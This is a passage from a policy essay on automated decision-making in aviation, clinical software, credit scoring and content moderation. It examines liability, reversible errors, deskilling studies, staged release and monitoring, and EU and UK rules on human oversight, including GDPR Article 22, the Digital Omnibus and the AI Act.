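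The family could lose even with complete records. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients whose sepsis the software negligently missed, 120 die, but only 100 would have died if staff had received an alert. The missing alerts therefore caused 20 deaths, but the chance that an alert would have saved any one of the 120 is only 20 in 120, or about 17 percent. The ordinary civil standard requires more than 50 percent, so except in courts that compensate for a lost chance of survival, all 120 families would lose, and a regulator who relied on lawsuits to reveal harm would miss all 20 deaths.

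The European Commission tried to make such claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duties unless it proved otherwise, according to TCI Law's *AI Liability*. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do.

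The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation of AI, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*).

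The directive would have given the family the scores and the threshold, a large part of what they lack. But they would still have had to prove that the missing alert caused the death, and the 17 percent would have made that harder.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive still gives victims some help. It treats software as a product, so a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and it has its own disclosure rules and presumptions. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

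Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that national courts could reach results close to those of the withdrawn directive by relying on circumstantial evidence. The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer fault when the circumstances strongly suggest it. This would help a pedestrian hit by a falling delivery drone, but it would do little for the family, because patients often die of sepsis even when nobody is at fault.

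Complaining is cheaper than suing, but as the moderation figures showed, complaints reveal only the errors that people know about and choose to contest.

### Errors that someone can undo

All four sectors have both reversible and irreversible errors.

| Sector | Usually reversible | Usually irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Flight automation | A drift off course in cruise that the pilots notice | A crash |
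| Clinical decision support | A needless referral that a specialist corrects | A cancer missed until it has spread |
| Credit scoring | A refusal that the lender reconsiders within days | A home that goes to another buyer while the applicant appeals |
| Content moderation | A removed post that the platform restores within hours | A threat left up until someone acts on it |

Whether an error can be reversed often depends on how quickly someone finds it. Suppose moderation software mistakes a quotation for a threat and removes a candidate's post two days before an election. The platform restores the post a week later and records the error as corrected, but the voters who would have read it have already voted.

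Money can make up for some losses. If a lender wrongly refuses someone a three-year loan of $10,000 at 9 percent, and the applicant borrows elsewhere at 15 percent, the applicant pays about $1,030 more in interest. The first lender could reimburse that amount, but it would have to know whom to pay, and a lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid it.

The table also suggests a compromise in which a regulator lets software take actions alone if mistakes can be reversed, and requires stronger evidence for actions where they can't. For example, eye-screening software could refer patients to a specialist on weak evidence, but would need strong evidence to tell them they don't need one. A platform could let software hide a suspected threat for an hour while a person looks at it. This compromise doesn't help in aviation, because an aircraft that turns away from a false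 hazard may fly into a real one.

### Bringing the human back

The Polish colonoscopy study mentioned earlier bears on the fourth premise. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors at four centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not on others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the software was installed with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma (a precancerous growth) fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, so the AI appears to help only when compared with unaided doctors after installation.

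| Comparator | Without AI | With AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same doctors after installation, on days without AI | 22.4 percent | 25.3 percent | 2.9 points better |
| The same doctors before installation | 28.4 percent | 25.3 percent | 3.1 points worse |

Either of these differences could be due to chance. But if the decline in unaided detection is real, the doctors who would take over if the software failed have become worse at the job. The software also looks better, because it is compared with their unaided work. A hospital that tested the software only after installing it could conclude that it was right to depend on the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a similar effect exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials, where the doctors in the comparison may also have been using AI regularly.

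The study has serious limits. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each inspection took. Patients were also slightly younger in the second period, although the decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex. Centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

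Critics also questioned the interpretation. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at what the tool does reliably and focus on other tasks. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

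A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal, though some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last phase.

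Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so unaided skill may dip during regular use and recover later. That is reassuring for a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but not for one whose AI fails without warning, because its doctors would have to take over when their unaided skill was lowest.

The doctors in both studies also kept their jobs and went on examining patients. An organisation that dismisses its loan officers or moderators has to recruit and train new ones before it can return to human decisions, and the people who could have trained them may have left. Depending on software can prevent a fair test even when the software only advises people. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for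 patient care.

### What real use can show

Defenders of permitting automation by default have a strong reply to these objections, which is that some evidence, like Waymo's driverless mileage, comes only from real use. Real use also covers a variety of conditions that few trials can match. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first Epic model scored from 47 to 83 percent on the same ranking measure in outside tests. A single trial at a hospital where the model scored well would have misled many other hospitals.

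Advance review also takes time. The FDA received an application for Bayesian Health's sepsis tool in March 2025 and cleared the tool at the end of April 2026, almost 14 months later. If the tool saves lives, some patients died because of the wait. Meanwhile, hospitals could keep using older tools that nobody had reviewed.

Staged release is meant to provide evidence from real use while limiting harm. The operator first runs the software without acting on its output, as Meta does with new moderation systems. It then uses the software on a small group and expands only if the results are good enough. The Utah prescription pilot has similar stages but no stated pass mark and no comparison group.

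The size of each stage affects both how many errors a worse machine causes and how likely the operator is to detect the problem. Suppose people make a serious error in 2 of every 1,000 cases and a new machine makes one in 3 of every 1,000. If an operator uses the machine for a million cases in its first year and reviews the results only at the end, the machine will cause 1,000 additional serious errors. A first stage of 10,000 cases would cause about 10. The operator would expect 20 errors at the old rate and might decide to stop at 29, a total that a machine as accurate as people would reach less than 5 percent of the time. But the worse machine would still have about a 40 percent chance of staying below that limit and passing. With 30,000 cases and a limit of 74 errors, the operator would catch it 96 percent of the time, but the stage would cause about 30 additional errors.

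Staging is therefore far better than releasing the machine everywhere at once, but a first stage small enough to be harmless may be too small to show whether wider use would cause harm. The calculation also assumes that the operator finds every serious error and knows the old error rate exactly. Often neither is true, so monitoring matters as much as staging.

### What to monitor, and who can stop the system

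An operator that counts only alerts and complaints would have missed most of the problems described above. It needs at least five measurements.

| What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample of all cases, including those the machine did not flag | Omissions that nobody complains about |
| What happened to people afterwards, such as deaths or defaults | Harm that continues even though staff and machine agree |
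| The machine's accuracy before any person has acted on the case | A machine that relies on people's work |
| Results for each site and type of case | A local failure hidden by a good average |
| People's performance without the machine | A fallback that is getting worse |

Even outcomes can mislead if the machine changes them. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may show a false alarm, so a useful model can look worse the more it helps. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues that approval before use is insufficient for models that influence treatment, and calls for frequent checks afterwards. The cleanest remedy is to have people decide a randomly chosen group of cases without the machine. This also preserves a human baseline for comparison and gives staff regular practice. Withholding the machine from these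 cases is hard to justify once it is clearly better, but by then the operator has the evidence it needed.

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved AI models in health care included plans for surveillance after release. The FDA has asked for public comments on how to measure performance in real use, what should trigger a response, and what that response should be, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

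Monitoring limits harm only if someone can act on the results. At each site, someone who is not responsible for the savings from automation should be able to switch the system off without asking the maker. But that person sees only one site, and the same fault may be harming people at hundreds of others, so the regulator needs reports from every site and the power to suspend the system at all of them. If the regulator had had those reports and that power in 2021, it could have made hospitals justify keeping the first Epic model instead of leaving each hospital to find the study and decide for itself.

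Before the release begins, the operator should write down which results will make it stop the release. Once it has spent money and reassigned staff, it will have reasons to explain away a bad month. It should also practise stopping, because a hospital that has never run a ward for a week without its software doesn't know whether it can switch the software off.

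## How regulators set a default and change it

A regulator needs the legal power to demand evidence if it wants hospitals to justify keeping a machine or lenders to justify dropping their loan officers. Regulators in the four sectors use six main legal means, which differ in who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does.

| Legal means | Example | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition with exceptions | The EU ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects | The organisation must show that an exception applies |
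| Prior approval | Certification of airliners | The maker must show that the product meets a standard before anyone uses it |
| Exemption by definition | US medical software whose advice a clinician can check | The maker decides whether its product fits, and the regulator has to prove it wrong |
| Enforcement discretion | The FDA's 2026 policy on software that gives a single recommendation | Nobody has to show the regulator that the product works while the policy lasts |
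| Temporary waiver | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | The operator must report results and make its case again when the waiver expires |
| Human review afterwards | Complaints about removed posts or refused loans in the EU | The person affected has to ask |

Prohibition with exceptions and prior approval both require a human by default, but only prior approval necessarily involves checking whether the machine works. An exception can rest on something else, such as an applicant's consent to a credit score that nobody has compared with a loan officer's judgment. In aviation, passengers' consent can't replace an airliner's certification. The party that relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies. The US Supreme Court called this a general rule of statutory interpretation in *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), and the GDPR's accountability principle has a similar effect in Europe.

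When a product is exempt by definition, the argument is about what it is rather than how well it performs. A maker can design its software to fit the definition, for example by displaying the medical guidelines behind each suggestion. Whoever controls the definition can also move the burden of proof without new evidence about the machine. The EU's Court of Justice did this in the SCHUFA case when it counted a credit score as a decision, and the CFPB moved the burden the other way when it narrowed what counts as discrimination under Regulation B.

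Under enforcement discretion, a rule stays in place but the agency says it will not apply it. Outsiders can seldom challenge this in the United States. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. A patients' group that thinks the FDA is too lenient with medical software therefore has to persuade the FDA. The software's maker still faces risks, since the agency can change its policy and injured patients may sue.

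Who bears the burden of proof under a temporary waiver depends on whether it expires automatically. Suppose the results are unclear after a year. The operator has to justify extending a waiver that expires. If the waiver instead continues until someone withdraws it, the regulator has to justify ending it, and the machine stays in use in the meantime. Utah's waiver lapses unless the state extends it, whereas the FAA's single-pilot exemption for certain Cessna jets lasted 40 years.

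A right to human review does not settle who bears the burden of proof in the review. A reviewer can assess a loan application afresh, so that the lender has to justify the refusal, or can ask the applicant to show that the software made a mistake. An applicant with a borderline file might succeed under the first approach but not the second. The EU's consumer credit directive gives a right to a review without specifying which kind.

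### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR combines a prohibition with a right to human review. Rijo traces it to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other automated decisions about individuals, and the present version, in the GDPR, has applied since 2018.

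The article's three exceptions require different evidence. An organisation that relies on a law must point to one that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. One that relies on explicit consent must show that the person gave it freely, which is doubtful if refusing consent means getting no loan. One that relies on a contract must show that the automated decision was necessary to enter into the contract or carry it out. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest.

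The meaning of "necessary" matters most to lenders. In their 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that automation is not necessary if an effective but less intrusive method exists. They accepted that a very large number of cases could make human review impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications. On this reading, an organisation has to explain why people couldn't have made the decisions, but it doesn't have to show that they would have made worse ones.

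### The UK replaces the prohibition

The UK removed this requirement for most decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR replaced Article 22. An organisation may now make significant decisions by machine alone, without first finding an exception, if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must

- give people information about such decisions,
- let them make representations,
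- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest the decision.

The list closely resembles the safeguards that EU law attaches to decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. The UK therefore kept the protections that apply after a decision but dropped most of the test that applied before it. An organisation still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, such as a legitimate interest, and must be able to show that its safeguards exist.

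UK law still prohibits fully automated decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, with limited exceptions. The organisation must show either that the person explicitly consented, or that the decision served a substantial public interest and was necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The same law therefore contains both defaults, and which one applies depends on the kind of data rather than on how much harm a mistake would do. A lender can automatically refuse a mortgage based on income and debts, but faces a stricter test for automatically refusing a small loan based on health data.

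### The European proposal

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data law. The draft would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

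AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Organisations would still have had to show that one of the listed conditions applied. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so replacing the ban with a list of conditions could have helped organisations in borderline cases. The change to the necessity test would have had a clearer effect, because organisations would no longer have had to explain why a person couldn't make the decision.

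The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, must both agree to EU legislation of this kind. The Council's first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the new structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the change. In April, the country then chairing the negotiations wrote in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that the revised text preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". However, the revised text kept the Commission's easier test of contractual necessity.

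A later draft, from the Council of the EU (2026) in June, contains the same explanation of necessity and the Commission's statement that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. That statement compares only automated methods, whereas the 2017 guidelines also allow a comparison with a person. The Council rejected the Commission's more visible change to Article 22 but accepted the one that matters more to lenders.

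The member states' ambassadors agreed a 179-page negotiating position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of its main points, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22, so the April and June drafts are the best guide to what the governments want from that article.

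Parliament has not settled its position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that two parliamentary committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions in a joint draft in June. But according to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and the camps were still far apart in October. The commissioner responsible, Michael McGrath, hopes Parliament will have a position in the first quarter of 2027. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that an adviser to one member expects the talks to run past the usual target of February. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, and the existing Article 22 applies until they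 do.

The Commission itself had to meet a fairly low standard of proof to propose these changes. It published no impact assessment, and many governments complained about this, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June. It did estimate that the Omnibus could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, as NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports, but that figure covers far more than Article 22. An impact assessment could have estimated how many people an easier necessity test might harm. Without one, the Commission had an estimate of part of C2, the cost of keeping humans needlessly in the earlier formula for the standard of proof, and little to compare it with.

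The governments also argued over the burden of proof in a less prominent part of the package. People can ask an organisation what data it holds on them. According to Rijo, this is how most of them discover that a machine made a decision. Some governments wanted organisations to be able to refuse a request if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive or abusive. The objection in the June note was that this would lower the organisations' burden of proof and affect people's rights. A refused applicant who can't get the data may never learn that Article 22 applied, so changing this procedure could weaken the prohibition without changing its text.

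### One refused loan under three versions

Suppose Ana asks an online lender for €8,000. Software rejects her application within a minute because her credit history is too short, and no person sees the application. The lender receives 200 applications a day. A loan officer would need about 15 minutes for each, so seven full-time officers could read them all.

Under the current EU rule, Ana's lender needs an exception. If it relies on the contract exception, it must explain why seven officers could not do the work, and it will probably struggle. A lender with 20,000 applications a day would need nearly 700 officers, so it would have a stronger argument. The current test therefore favours large lenders, although their mistakes affect more people. Ana's lender could instead ask for her explicit consent, but for that consent to be freely given, it might have to offer a human assessment to anyone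 who declines, which would also require officers.

Under the Council's drafts, the seven officers no longer matter. The lender only has to show that it needed to decide whether Ana was creditworthy before offering a contract, which is easy because EU consumer credit law requires lenders to assess this. The Commission's version gives the same result. The prohibition would still restrict decisions with a weaker connection to a contract. For example, a bank that automatically closed Ana's account because of her social media posts would find it hard to show that this was necessary to provide the account.

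If Ana applies in the UK, the lender needs no exception unless the software used sensitive data. If the software inferred an illness from her payments to a clinic and counted that against her, the lender would have to meet the stricter test.

The table shows what happens if the lender relies on the contract, uses no sensitive data and can't produce a particular piece of evidence.

| What the lender cannot show | EU now | EU under the Council's drafts | UK |
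|---|---|---|---|
| That people could not reasonably have made the decision | Lender probably loses | No effect | No effect |
| That the contract required a decision of this kind | Lender loses | Lender loses | No effect |
| That Ana could obtain human intervention | Lender loses | Lender loses | Lender loses |
| That the software is as accurate as a loan officer | No effect | No effect | No effect |

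All three versions let Ana ask for a person to review the refusal, so for most borrowers the practical difference is whether a person might have read the file beforehand. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people like Ana, 50 of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 30 of the refusals. The other 970 stand under the UK rule and the Council's drafts. The current EU rule might have made the lender use loan officers instead, but they would have made mistakes of their own, and the lender would not have had to measure those either.

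### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

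Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone from biometric data at a distance. At least two people must then normally verify the match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not require anyone to review Ana's credit refusal. A lender could comply by having a team that monitors the system and can overrule it, so Article 14 does not prevent the solely automated decisions that Article 22 regulates.

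The maker of a credit scoring system checks its own compliance before selling it, and authorities can demand the documents. The maker must show that a person could step in, but the Act doesn't specify how many errors that person must catch. The check covers the person's authority, information and competence better than it covers their time, which the maker doesn't control.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028. Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Content moderation is not on the Act's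 list of high-risk uses. Aircraft fall under separate aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

A postponement can have effects long after the new date, because the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market before that date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A maker that releases a credit scoring system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14, even if lenders use the system for years.

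The delay also shows how much the default matters when there is no agreed test. The Commission had wanted to delay the duties until technical standards were ready, because makers would otherwise not know what evidence was enough. EASA has no agreed pass mark for single-pilot flying either. In aviation the second pilot stays until someone can define and pass the test, but under the AI Act lenders can keep using the software while standards bodies work on the test.

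### What moves regulators

Pilots have stayed in the cockpit, while EU law has never required a moderator to approve each removal. Five explanations for this difference seem plausible: accidents, organised professions, costs, the existence of an approving body, and trade competition. Comparing only pilots and moderators can't distinguish most of these explanations, because nearly every factor favours keeping the pilot and letting software replace the moderator. Adding the flight engineer and the Utah doctors who used to renew prescriptions makes the comparison more informative.

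| Person | Would a failure be obvious? | Organised profession | Savings from removal | Approving body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pilot | Yes | Strong | Small under current rules on working hours | Yes | Kept |
| Flight engineer | Yes | Strong | One of three cockpit salaries | Yes | Removed |
| Content moderator | Seldom | Weak | Very large | No | Not required for each removal |
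| Doctor renewing a prescription in Utah | Seldom | Strong | A doctor's time on every renewal | Yes, but the state waived its rules | Being removed in stages |

Accidents change the rules. The two 737 MAX crashes led Congress to demand better evidence about how pilots respond, and plane crashes get official investigations, unlike wrongly removed posts. But accidents don't always strengthen the case for keeping a human. Both aircraft had two pilots, and Congress changed the tests instead of adding a third. In content moderation, scandals often involve a violent video that stayed up too long, which gives lawmakers a reason to demand faster removal and platforms a reason to rely more on software. Accidents also can't explain why cockpits lost the flight engineer but kept the second pilot, since a mistake in either case could have caused a crash.

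Organised professions can force a regulator to explain itself, as the pilots' union did when it obtained the 1981 task force on cockpit crews. Moderators, many of whom work for outside contractors, have had less influence. But the pilots' union lost that year, when it faced good evidence from two-pilot jets, and Utah refused its medical licensing board's request to suspend the prescription pilot programme. A strong profession seems to win when the evidence or the savings also support its position.

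Cost could explain the outcome in all four cases, since the second pilot, the only person who clearly stayed, is also the one whose removal would save little. It explains moderation complaints less well, because the largest platforms could afford human review and the DSA still doesn't clearly require it. Cost also can't be the whole reason for keeping the second pilot, because EASA's test excludes it. If single-pilot flying saved airlines a lot of money, manufacturers would have more reason to pay for the missing evidence, which might eventually change the result.

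Whether a sector already had an approving body best explains its original default. Airliners needed certificates long before anyone proposed flying them with one pilot, so the second pilot stays if the regulator does nothing. Online platforms began without needing anyone's permission to remove a post, so keeping a moderator in each decision would have taken a new law. The slow progress of the Digital Omnibus shows how hard it can be to change a default by legislation, even when the Commission wants the change.

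An approving body may also be cautious for its own sake. A congressional committee blamed the FAA for approving the MAX, but an agency is much less likely to face an inquiry over patients who died while it reviewed a useful machine. This gives officials a reason to weigh C1 more heavily than the public would. But having an approving body doesn't guarantee that the default will require a human. Congress exempted some medical software from the FDA's review, and Utah's licensing authority agreed not to enforce its own rules.

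Trade competition explains recent changes better than it explains where the sectors started. The Commission justified the Digital Omnibus by the urgent need to restore Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. White reports that Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the Council's position would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness. But Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, complains in heise's *Digital "Omnibus"* that the Commission's drafts "reproduce proposals from the major Big Tech companies article by article".

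Competition can't be the reason that EU law lets software remove posts first, because the DSA already allowed this years before the Omnibus. It has also had limited effect on Article 22, where the governments kept the prohibition despite wanting to help businesses. Aircraft makers compete internationally too, but an airline that flies abroad needs other countries to accept its crews, so a country that allowed single-pilot airliners on its own would gain little on international routes. A country that loosens its credit-scoring rules, by contrast, can help its lenders at home immediately.
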